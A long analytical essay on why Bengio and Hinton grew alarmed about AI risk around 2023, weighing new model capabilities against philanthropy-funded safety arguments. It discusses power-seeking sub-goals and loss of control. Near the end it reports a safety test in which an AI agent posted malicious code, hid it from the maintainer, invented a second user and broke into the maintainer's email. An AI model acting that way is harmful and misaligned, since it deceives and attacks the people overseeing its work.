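For almost a decade, Bengio had been trying to give deep learning what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition. He judged ChatGPT by that standard. According to his 2023 essay, he first looked for its failures and soon found incoherent answers, which he took as a sign that AI was still "way off" in deliberate reasoning.

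Within a month or two, Bengio was increasingly impressed by ChatGPT. It sometimes made things up and contradicted itself, but it had largely mastered language and usually at least appeared to reason. On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, he said that he and most of his colleagues had thought this level of competence was perhaps 10 or 20 years away.

GPT-4 followed in March, and Bengio saw clear progress on reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this without changing the basic design, by using more computing power and training for longer or on more or better data. He had argued in several papers that deliberate reasoning would require ingredients that existing systems lacked. If larger models kept getting better at reasoning anyway, they might already have some of those ingredients.

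Bengio's own research also gave him reason to revise his estimates. For more than two years he had been working on a new way to train large neural networks, which he thought might close the remaining gap with human intelligence. If greater scale was enough, human-level AI might arrive soon, and if it wasn't, he might be close to finding what was missing. Few people outside the field had evidence of this kind from their own work, which may help explain why a chatbot shook him more than its ordinary users, even though he had helped invent the technology.

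By summer 2023 Bengio expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence". He gave his earlier estimate only in retrospect, and his versions of it differ. His essay puts it at decades to centuries, he told the New Yorker's programme that human-level AI had seemed "maybe" 50 years off, and he agreed when Lovely described the old range as 20 to 100 years. There is still good evidence that his estimate shortened, since he said in 2019 that human-level AI was "not for tomorrow". In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

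Bengio became alarmed about misuse before he became alarmed about losing control of AI. Soon after he signed the pause letter in March, he explained why on his website (Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*). He wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and attributed the change to an "unexpected acceleration". Most of his reasons concerned people's actions. He feared that people would use AI for political disinformation, that a few companies or countries would gain too much power, and that competition would make companies less careful and less open. He also mentioned future autonomous systems that might depart from human goals, but said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous.

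In the same post he distanced himself from "long-termism", the view, influential among effective altruists, that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. He disagreed with much of what its supporters had written about existential risk, and he thought harm to people alive today was more tangible and should not be neglected. This counts against the idea that the movement had converted him, since he took care to say, when he first went public, that he did not share its philosophy.

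His concern about losing control of AI grew during the spring, partly because of Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to set its own sub-goals and act on the internet. It showed how easily someone could convert a system that only answered questions into one that pursued goals. Bengio began reading more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

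In a 2026 interview, Bengio recalled hoping that somebody could reassure him, and talking to people who thought everything would be fine. They did not convince him. By the summer of 2023 he had also adopted an argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. It held that AI that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can share knowledge through speech, which conveys about 39 bits per second. Bengio had signed the pause letter two months before the talk, so the talk cannot have started his change of mind.

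The models led Bengio to read the safety literature, which other people had spent years writing, some of them with philanthropic funding. The field's earlier work could therefore influence him after the models shocked him as well as before. Krueger could still influence him too, and Bengio thanks him at the end of the 2023 essay.

### "One plus one equals two"

Bengio told Lovely that Russell's book had persuaded him nobody knew how to make very capable AI safe. He put this together with his new belief that such AI might arrive in five years: "when my timeline changed, like, one plus one equals two."

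Suppose people need *S* years to learn how to control human-level AI, and it arrives in *H* years. There is a serious danger if *S* is greater than *H*. Someone who thinks control will be easy puts *S* close to zero, so cutting *H* from 50 to 10 makes no difference. Someone who thinks the problem might take 30 years can relax when *H* is 50 but not when it is 10. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same chatbot could impress two experts and frighten only one of them.

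Bengio's views on the two quantities changed at different times:

| Period | Can people control it? | How far off is it? | Alarmed? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Not a serious worry | Far off | No | Mostly recalled later, by Krueger and Bengio |
| About 2016 | A valid concern for a few people | Far from imminent | No | Written then, in forum comments |
| 2019 | Not certain, but probably | "Not for tomorrow" | No | Written then, by Bengio |
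| Summer 2023 | Nobody yet knows how | 5 to 20 years | Yes | Written then, by Bengio |

In the more than five years between the grant and ChatGPT, Bengio had the money, contact with safety researchers and Russell's book, and none of it alarmed him. Then he came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and within months he was alarmed. This is strong evidence that exposure was not enough by itself, and that the models determined when he changed his mind.

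It is much weaker evidence that the earlier exposure had no effect. Before he read Russell, Bengio would have said that people could simply build AI to do what they wanted. If he had still believed that in 2023, he might have concluded that powerful AI was coming sooner than expected and that this was mostly good news.

Even without his earlier exposure to safety arguments, Bengio might have caught up quickly. Russell's *Human Compatible* had been in print for more than three years, and Bengio looked for safety research as soon as he was worried. His first reasons for supporting a pause, disinformation and concentrated power, did not depend on Russell's argument. By autumn he was telling Lovely that "you don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment, because some people would deliberately build machines that put their own interests first. On balance, his earlier exposure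 probably made his alarm quicker and more likely, but it is harder to believe that he would never have become alarmed without it.

Philanthropy can account for only part of that exposure. Krueger came on his own initiative, and Russell was worried before anyone funded him, although Open Philanthropy had been supporting his research centre for about three years when his book came out. The strongest evidence for the funders' influence is the Asilomar conference, because Bengio said in 2017 that the discussions there had impressed him. The conference may have led indirectly to his reading Russell's preprint two years later, but a leading deep learning researcher was an obvious person to ask anyway. The evidence that the grant influenced him is the weakest. Bengio's 2023 essay discusses Russell's book at some length but mentions neither the grant nor the conference.

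Krueger had also changed his mind after seeing what a language model could do, ten years before ChatGPT had the same effect on his supervisor. He had worried for years that competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines, but he thought real AI was probably at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online lectures and saw a neural network, much cruder than ChatGPT, write text one letter at a time and invent plausible new words. In his memoir he says that his estimate fell from a century to a couple of decades in a single afternoon, and that he was alarmed.

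### Why it took him so long

In recent interviews Bengio has blamed himself, more than a lack of evidence, for not worrying sooner. He told Fortune in January 2026 that psychologists use the term "motivated cognition" for people's tendency to avoid thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are (Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He said he had treated his own research this way until it "exploded in my face thinking about my children".

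He went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 16 April 2026. Bengio said that before 2023 he had been exposed to Krueger, Russell's book and some of the safety literature, but had not paid much attention because he was "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. He explained that he was working to make AI smarter and that people want to feel good about their work, adding, "It's not money."

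Bengio had expressed this idea before 2026. In his 2023 essay he admitted to "somehow looking the other way", and he told the New Yorker's programme that it was more comfortable to think one's work was good for humanity. But he now presents the long timeline as an excuse as well as a mistaken estimate. If he is right, more grants and meetings before 2022 would probably have achieved little, because until the models improved he could answer anyone who raised the subject by pointing to the long timeline.

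Bengio says that reason alone is too weak to overcome this kind of resistance, and that love for his children overcame it for him. That love may explain why he acted on a shorter timeline instead of finding another excuse, but not why he did so in 2023, since he had loved his children for years. He also mentions his grandchild, who was about a year old when ChatGPT came out, so his family feeling may have been stronger than usual. Still, more capable models explain the timing much better.

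Wiblin, who shares Bengio's concern about AI, was uneasy with the psychological explanation. He pointed out that sceptics explain the worry in a similar way, saying that worried people have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work matters. Bengio had once made the science fiction claim himself, if Krueger remembers correctly. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that people have to answer the sceptics' arguments one by one, and that he might be wrong. He said he did not know why love had moved him when other researchers with children carried on as before, or "why it works for some people and not for others".

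## Why did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind?

Geoffrey Hinton had less recorded contact with safety advocates than Yoshua Bengio, but he doubted much earlier that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, and was saying so by 2015. In 2022 and early 2023 he changed his mind about how soon such machines might exist. He credits Google's language models and his own research at the company, which persuaded him that digital computers might learn better than brains do.

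### What he thought in 2015

For most of his career, Hinton expected to be dead long before anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile, that he thought of his work as part of a project that might succeed a century later. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film made neural networks look promising, and it didn't bother him that the machine destroying the world was one. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers Hinton at that time as an "ebullient advocate" for an unfashionable approach.

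The best evidence of what Hinton thought about the danger comes from a 2015 meeting at the Royal Society in London, where he gave the keynote speech. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was also there. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian was following Bostrom for a profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (also titled *The Philosopher of Doomsday*), and heard the two men talking at the end of the day.

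Earlier, Bostrom had complained to the audience that people fell into two camps. One thought trying to control advanced AI was probably hopeless, and the other thought the problem would solve itself, so neither saw any reason to make an effort. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect anyone to achieve AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless".

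Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant AI would not be a cause for good. He answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

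The fear Hinton volunteered was therefore about governments misusing AI. Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI at all. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has prepared her for it, but there was otherwise "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

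Eight years later, Hinton gave nearly the same argument as a reason for alarm. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator, Lazarus (2023) struggled to name a case of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. Hinton said the only one he knew was a mother and her baby.

Hinton therefore already thought, well before 2023, that a very intelligent machine might be impossible to control. Bengio, by his own account, might still have said in 2018 that people could simply build machines to do what they wanted. Hinton didn't have that reassurance in 2015, but he was 67 and didn't expect such machines before 2070.

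Hinton thought control was hopeless, so the distant date should have comforted him less than it did, and he should have been alarmed in 2015. Extra time helps only if people can use it to learn how to control the machines. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks looked distant and uncertain. He had an opinion about control but had not let it affect his plans, much as Bengio understood Stuart Russell's book without digesting what it meant for him.

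Bostrom does not seem to have persuaded Hinton of anything that day, since Bostrom asked questions and Hinton had his answers ready. But Hinton may have come across the argument in *Superintelligence* or its press coverage. He may also have thought of it himself, since the comparison with a mother and baby needs no technical knowledge and appears to be his own.

### The joke

When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton first mentioned PaLM, a large language model from Google. It could explain why a joke he had made up was funny, and "that shocked me," he said. For years he had told people that AI would take a long time to do this, and he used it as a test of how far the technology had come.

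Explaining a joke is harder than repeating one, because the system has to find a meaning that the joke leaves unstated and work out what a listener would have expected instead. Hinton's joke was new, so PaLM could not have copied an explanation from the internet. But a single joke is weak evidence about a machine's intelligence, and nobody can repeat the test because Hinton had forgotten the joke within a few months.

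Rothman describes a similar experiment with ChatGPT. Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview about AI, and he wrote back, "Fox News is an oxy moron." He then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it answered that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing Fox to the addictive drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, even though ChatGPT had needed the hint. Fox may have contacted him because his warnings had already made him famous, so the exchange is better evidence of how he judged the models than of what first alarmed him.

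These results meant more to Hinton than to most users because he had a theory about them. When Wright interviewed him in 1983, most AI researchers assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine, but Hinton thought a network could learn them. In a 2018 lecture that Wright quotes, Hinton said it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let it learn from text. Many sceptics call language models glorified autocomplete because they work by predicting the next word. Hinton replied to Rothman that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands what the text is about.

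Hinton saw PaLM's explanation of the joke as a sign that his own theory was correct and that the technology had advanced much further than he had expected. Someone who thought of PaLM as autocomplete could treat the explanation as a curiosity, so Hinton's shock did depend on beliefs he already held. But those beliefs were about neural networks, and he had formed them decades before anyone funded AI safety.

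### Fewer connections, more knowledge

Hinton was also struck by how small the models were. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports Hinton's estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, or 100 to 200 times fewer. Yet Hinton said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Brown reports that Hinton raised that figure to a thousand times at the May 2023 conference where he warned about AI.

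Taken literally, these figures mean that GPT-4 stored at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does (100 times the knowledge in one-hundredth of the connections). Hinton suggested that the models might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better, and that artificial networks were "kind of wimpy attempts" to imitate them.

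It also changed what he thought further progress would require. He had assumed that software would have to become about as complex as the brain to become much more capable. If a system with 1% of the brain's connections could already reason, making it bigger might be enough. Time estimated that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years at the rate companies were enlarging them. Hinton had thought AI would overtake people in 30 to 50 years, and he now thought 5 to 20 more likely. His memory of the earlier estimate fits what he told Bostrom, since 2070 was 47 years away in 2023.

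The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how to measure everything a person knows, so "hundreds of times more" is an impression. GPT-4 had also read vastly more text than any person could, so it would probably know more facts even if it learned less from each text. Judged by how much training it needs, the brain still has the better learning algorithm. Yann LeCun pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours, while self-driving cars had taken hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

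Hinton's partial answer was that a model learns new things quickly once it has been through its basic training. Hamilton compares this to a physicist, who can make sense of new experimental results faster than a high school student can. But the amount a model reads in training is hard to dismiss as an unfair advantage, because no brain could read that much. Hinton's work at Google had made him think about why a brain couldn't.

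### What digital computers can do that brains can't

In his last few years at Google, Hinton was trying to make AI more like the brain. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. The strengths of a neural network's connections are a long list of numbers, so any suitable computer can load the list and run the same network. For this to work, different computers have to carry out exactly the same calculation. Hinton wrote in his lecture summary that this takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

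Hinton wanted to give up this separation. In the analog chips he had in mind, the strength of each connection would be a physical property of the chip, namely how easily electricity flows through that spot. The chips would not have to be identical, because each would learn to use its own quirks. This would need a new learning algorithm that worked without a good description of the chip it was running on. Hinton told Rothman that the change might cut AI's power use from a megawatt to 30 watts, about as much as a brain uses and a reduction of more than 30,000 times.

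The drawback is that nobody could copy what such a chip had learned into another chip, because its connection strengths would suit only its own quirks. Each new chip would "have to go to school", as Hinton put it, and its knowledge would disappear when it broke. He called the idea "mortal computing".

Hinton had known about this difference between brains and computers since he was a student at Cambridge. The philosopher Bernard Williams had pointed out that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software doesn't depend on its hardware. For decades Hinton took the brain as his model. Trying to build a machine that worked the same way made him see how much the brain loses because its thoughts depend on its hardware.

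Digital copies of a network can share what they learn because they start out identical. Suppose that a company makes 10,000 copies and gives each of them different text to read. Every copy works out how much its connections should change in order to predict its own text better. The copies then exchange these changes, and each applies the average. If *w* is the strength of one connection and the *n* copies propose the changes *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ, then in every copy the new strength is

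*w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

For example, suppose there are two copies and the connection has a strength of 0.50 in both. The copy trained on chemistry calculates an increase of 0.04, and the copy trained on law calculates a decrease of 0.02. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both copies set the connection to 0.51. After doing this for every connection, the copies are identical again and both have learned from chemistry and law. They can then repeat the process with new text.

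Two people can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. In a 2023 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton told Rothman that he would gain nothing from learning the connection strengths in Rothman's brain. A person has to put what they have learned into sentences, and the listener has to reconstruct it from those. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents this contrast as a second turning point for him, alongside PaLM's explanation of the joke.

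A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, compared with an assumed 100 billion for a network link. If a neural network has a trillion connections and the change to each one takes 16 bits to describe, one full set of changes is 16 trillion bits.

| What has to get across | By speech | By network link |
|---|---|---|
| The full set of changes, 16 trillion bits | About 13,000 years | 160 seconds |
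| Only the useful part, if that is one bit in a million | Nearly 5 days without a break | Still 160 seconds, if the copies send everything |

The first row exaggerates the advantage. Most of the changes are tiny, and many carry much the same information, so a set of changes contains less than 16 trillion bits of knowledge. Even if 99.9999% of the data is worthless, as assumed in the second row, the copies are still about 2,500 times faster.

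If 10,000 copies of a model each read for a day and share the results, every copy benefits from more than 27 years of reading. Ten thousand people could divide up the same reading, but if each took an hour to explain what they had learned, a listener would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to hear them all, and would forget much of it.

This is why Hinton stopped thinking brains were better. He now saw the brain's design as a good way to save energy, but one that makes each person learn almost everything from scratch. Digital computers use far more power, but they can accumulate more experience than fits into a human life, and a copy of their connection strengths outlasts any one machine. He told Lazarus he had concluded that "this might just be a much better form of intelligence", and that if it was, "it'll replace us".

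The calculation somewhat understates how well people share knowledge, because they don't rely on speech alone. A book can pass on one person's knowledge to millions of readers, and institutions let people use discoveries they don't understand. Sharing knowledge quickly also doesn't guarantee good judgement, and copies that learn from the same kind of text may all pick up the same mistakes. Hinton's argument is a strong reason to expect that machines can come to know more than people, but a weaker reason to expect them to be wiser or better at acting in the world.

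### From a better intelligence to a dangerous one

A machine could be more intelligent than people and still do as they ask, so Hinton needed a further argument that such machines might take over. He gave one in most of his 2023 interviews. A useful AI system has to be able to set sub-goals, just as someone who wants to fly to another country first has to get to an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to seek control whatever its goal is. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up, and who is learning to control her.

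Hinton also argued from evolution. If one of several highly intelligent systems started making as many copies of itself as it could, it would come to outnumber the others, as a more infectious virus does. Hinton saw no reason to think that being kind to people would help it compete.

Others had made the argument about sub-goals before Hinton. David Krueger had sent a version of it to Bengio's laboratory in 2015, Russell had illustrated it with a robot that fetches coffee, and Bostrom had described it in *Superintelligence*. Hinton told Rothman that he was "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and that other people had talked about them much more than he had.

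Hinton's case for alarm therefore has two parts with different histories. His view of how capable digital intelligence might become came from his own research and his experience with PaLM. The second part, about why a capable machine would seek power, was an argument that safety advocates, some of them with philanthropic funding, had been making for years. He could have worked it out himself, read it long before 2023, or picked it up that spring. He did listen to at least one well-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, around then. Shortly after leaving Google, Hinton said he had expected Yudkowsky to sound crazy but had decided he wasn't, although he thought Yudkowsky's talk of bombing data centres was unhelpful.

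### Why he spoke out in May 2023

Hinton was worried before he resigned. In March 2023, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he said it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. When Lazarus met him on the day the news of his resignation broke, Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. This fits Metz's report that Hinton's view of the models changed in 2022.

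Hamilton reported that Hinton had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Hinton himself told Lazarus that his reasons were "complicated". He first mentioned that he was 75 and found technical work increasingly hard, because it meant remembering many fine details. He also wanted to say publicly that Google had behaved responsibly, which people would find more credible once he no longer worked there. Google had owned chatbots for quite a long time without releasing them, he said, until competition from Microsoft and OpenAI left it no choice. He also thought that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent, even if nobody tells them to, and he wanted to be free of that.

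Hinton said what he did in May 2023 because models had become more capable, but the timing owed much to his age and his job at Google. He might well have retired at about the same time even if his beliefs hadn't changed, and few people outside the field would have noticed. If he had come to the same beliefs at 55, he might have stayed at Google for years and said little.

Leaving Google may also have changed how strongly he put things. When Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would kill billions of people, he said 50%, and called his reasoning "very sloppy". He reasoned that someone who understands almost nothing about two possibilities should treat them as equally likely. In October 2023 he told an audience at the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over," and added that he hoped he was wrong (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed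 Convocation Hall event*). He may have become more worried over those months, or felt freer to say what he already thought.

Even if safety advocates influenced Hinton's view of the danger, they did not persuade him to support their main demand that spring, a six-month pause. He thought it was unrealistic even after he left Google. "China's not going to stop developing it for six months," he told Rothman. He also thought AI could do a great deal of good, particularly in medicine, and wanted people to put as much effort into preventing harm as into making AI more capable.

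### Grants and personal contacts

Philanthropists had little to offer Hinton financially. He had been working for Google since it bought his company, and he used the money from the sale to buy an island in Lake Huron. He says two experiences changed his mind, using PaLM and working on analog chips, and both came through his job at Google.

Neither Lazarus's interview nor Rothman's long profile mentions an effective altruist grant, adviser or conference as a reason Hinton changed his mind. This is weak evidence that none contributed, because neither journalist was investigating who had influenced him, and a casual conversation with a colleague would leave no public record.

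The most important personal contact on record is Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and business partner, who was chief scientist at OpenAI in 2023. Hinton told Lazarus that he talked to Sutskever regularly, and that Sutskever was "quite concerned" but did not think OpenAI could solve the problem by stopping its research. Sutskever had attended the Future of Life Institute's private conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Hinton had not, but ideas from the conference could have reached him through Sutskever, whom he trusted.

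But Sutskever also helped build the models that shocked others. He may have told Hinton about the risks, what the next models would be able to do, or both, and Hinton hasn't said which. Even if these conversations alarmed Hinton, it would be hard to attribute his alarm to philanthropy, because Sutskever's own work gave him reasons for concern.

Some of Hinton's colleagues in Toronto were also interested in safety. When an audience member at his October 2023 talk asked what students should do, he told them to work on AI safety and named Sutskever and two Toronto professors, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, as top researchers working on it. Grosse and Duvenaud belonged to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre where Hinton was chief scientific adviser, so they had plenty of opportunity to discuss safety with him. Sorensen, who reported on the talk, does not say whether they did so before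 he went public.

Organisations that study existential risk quickly gave Hinton a platform, but his invitation to lecture at Cambridge came too late to have changed his mind. He gave the lecture on 25 May 2023, less than four weeks after his resignation became public, and Bengio took the argument about copying from it. The hosts were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the university's engineering department and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which announced the event in *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023).

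The case that philanthropy influenced Hinton is thus weaker than the case that it influenced Bengio. Bengio's links were a conference, a grant and a close reading of Russell, whereas Hinton's were a mild letter he signed, a short conversation with Bostrom in which Hinton did most of the talking, and a former student with ties to both AI research and AI safety. Yet Hinton became alarmed at about the same time, which suggests that the new models could frighten a leading researcher who had less exposure than Bengio. Hinton did need some reason to think that people could not control a more intelligent machine, but he had had one since at least 2015.

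### His position in 2026

Hinton has since continued his public warnings through the Hinton Lectures, a series he co-founded that returned to Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *Renowned AI researcher Paul Christiano announced as 2026 lecturer*, 2026). He hosts the three evenings, at which safety researchers speak to the general public (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*).

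Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports him saying that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. His conversation with Bostrom shows that he was less optimistic than this in 2015, when he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people but carried on because discovery was "too sweet".

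Hinton's argument about control has hardly changed. He said in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, and compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He now applies the argument to a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. He said a system trained this way could learn to please its raters without pursuing the goals they intended.

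That year's lecturer, Paul Christiano, had helped to develop this training method at OpenAI. He went further than Hinton and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for it, and broke into the maintainer's email. In 2023 Hinton could only imagine an AI that treated people as obstacles and manipulated them to reach its goal. Christiano's example is one case from a safety test, and people had set the agent's task, but the behaviour is close to what Hinton had predicted.

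## What do colleagues with the same exposure show?

Bengio had heard the arguments, accepted a grant and seen the new models by the time he became alarmed, so his history alone isn't enough to fully separate their effects. Comparing him with his colleagues can help, because some of them were exposed to the same money, arguments or models and did not become alarmed.

### What a comparison can test

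A professor who took a safety grant and didn't fear catastrophe would show that grants aren't sufficient to cause that fear, and one who feared catastrophe without a grant would show that they aren't necessary. Stuart Russell was warning about AI in 2014, before he had a safety grant and eight years before ChatGPT, so neither grants nor chatbots are necessary.

A cause can matter without being necessary or sufficient. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do, yet smoking causes most cases. A few professors' cases can disprove a claim that something always or never happens, but they can't show how much a cause changes the odds of it happening.

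### Two professors on the same grant

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Montreal included $800,000 over four years for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, two computer scientists at McGill University. They had told the funder that they could productively use $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes them as "also interested in working on this agenda", meaning Bengio's safety research. They are the closest thing to a control group for Bengio, since they worked in the same city and took money from the same funder for the same purpose.

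Pineau did not become alarmed. In June 2023, a few weeks after Bengio signed the extinction statement, she called the conversation about existential risk "unhinged", according to *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023). She objected that worried people had "put an infinite cost on that outcome", which made it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally.

Her objection is about expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every finite harm, such as lost jobs or biased software. This is a fair complaint about arguments that count a practically unlimited number of future lives. It has less force against people who count only those alive today. For them, a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths,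 which is enormous but can still be compared with other harms. Bengio had distanced himself from long-termism that spring, so the objection does not fit his case well.

Pineau gave further reasons after leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, in May 2025. She told University Affairs, in *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, that there was "no realistic mechanism" to make AI domination the most likely trajectory. She said such scenarios assume continued exponential growth, which is very rare in the physical world, and she doubted there would be enough energy to sustain it. She also called it irresponsible to announce an imminent technological apocalypse, because frightening people without giving them the means to respond does harm. She gave the example of vaccine fears, which have brought back measles.

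The point about growth is reasonable, but for AI to become dangerous, growth only has to last until machines can outmanoeuvre people. The dispute is over whether limits on energy or data will stop it before then. Her claim about the most likely trajectory is also compatible with concern, since people routinely insure against outcomes they don't expect.

Pineau does take some severe risks seriously. At Meta, her researchers tested whether a model could help someone invent chemical or biological weapons, and withheld a program that could copy a person's voice from a single sample. By May 2026 she was chief AI officer at Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses. She said people had "gone around and essentially made people scared of AI", and named jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure as the real risks (The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant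 tumult* (2026)).

Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research when the extinction statement came out. According to the Center for AI Safety, none of the company's leaders signed it.

Precup's opinion is much harder to establish. Neither she nor Pineau is among the several hundred signers the Center for AI Safety lists first, nor are the six other professors Open Philanthropy named as leading the Montreal institute with Bengio. Precup heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office, according to her Mila biography, *Doina Precup*. DeepMind probably would not have stopped her from signing, since its chief executive and dozens of its staff signed. But people decline to sign statements for many reasons, so her absence from the list does not show what she thinks about extinction.

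Pineau's case disproves the claim that a grant was enough, but it is much weaker evidence on whether grants had any effect. As an illustration, a senior professor in Montreal might have had a 30% chance of becoming alarmed by 2023 without a grant and a 60% chance with one. Of the three grantees, only Bengio counts as alarmed here. The chance of exactly one alarmed grantee would then be 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 29%. If grants had no effect, it would be 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44%. The result favours "no effect" by only about 1.5 to 1, even though these invented numbers assume that a grant has a very large effect.

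Grants may also influence what people study more than what they believe. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told The Logic that "academics are always craving funding", and that the abundance of money had probably influenced junior faculty members "somewhat". This pressure should be weakest on senior professors with plenty of other funding, such as Bengio and Pineau.

### Yann LeCun

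LeCun had as much exposure to the arguments as almost anyone in his field. He had signed the 2015 letter, spoken at Asilomar and argued with Russell in 2019. In spring 2023 he was still arguing with safety advocates on Twitter. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* reproduces one exchange, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable". LeCun replied that Bengio was worried about catastrophic disruption, of politics for example. This was a fair reading, since Bengio still worried mainly about misuse at the time.

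LeCun's best-known objection is that the idea of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines," as he told the BBC (Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). In his view, people want power because evolution made them a social species that competes for status, and machines have no such history. Russell replied in 2019 that a machine might seek control simply because control helps with its task. So LeCun also has to argue that engineers will prevent this.

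Before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that nobody had yet invented the design for a human-level AI. Asking how to make it safe was therefore "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930", he said. He also rejected the idea that general intelligence would simply emerge.

Engineers made jets very safe by working on real engines rather than hypothetical ones, and they learned partly from crashes. That method works for AI only if the first serious failures are small enough for people to survive and correct. LeCun's analogy depends on this assumption, which is a large part of his disagreement with Bengio.

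At the Toronto debate, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun accepted that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, the same range Bengio gave that summer. He thought language models had fundamental limitations, so he expected it to come from other kinds of research, including his own. Mitchell thought his research would fail too, and that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

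In June 2023, LeCun's *H* (the years before human-level AI arrives) was not clearly longer than Bengio's. But he thought people would learn to control the machine while designing it, so *S* (the years people need to learn control) could never be much greater than *H*. Mitchell's *H* was so long that she could stay calm whatever the value of *S*.

In GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, an interviewer reports Bengio's view that people overplay the divide among scientists, and that he and LeCun differ on the timeframe. That may understate the disagreement, since LeCun has likened fear of AI to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. LeCun's position in Toronto suggests that they disagree about control at least as much as about timing.

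Bengio and Tegmark argued in Toronto that people had to acknowledge the danger in order to solve it, while LeCun said there was no danger, in part because he expected the problem to be solved. This is partly a disagreement over words, but if everyone relied on a future solution, fewer people would work on finding one.

### Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton, who works in Edmonton, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. He had an even more direct invitation to change his mind, because Bengio personally asked him to sign the pause letter. Sutton told The Logic that he "wasn't interested at all", and guessed that nobody had approached him about the extinction statement because his position was already clear.

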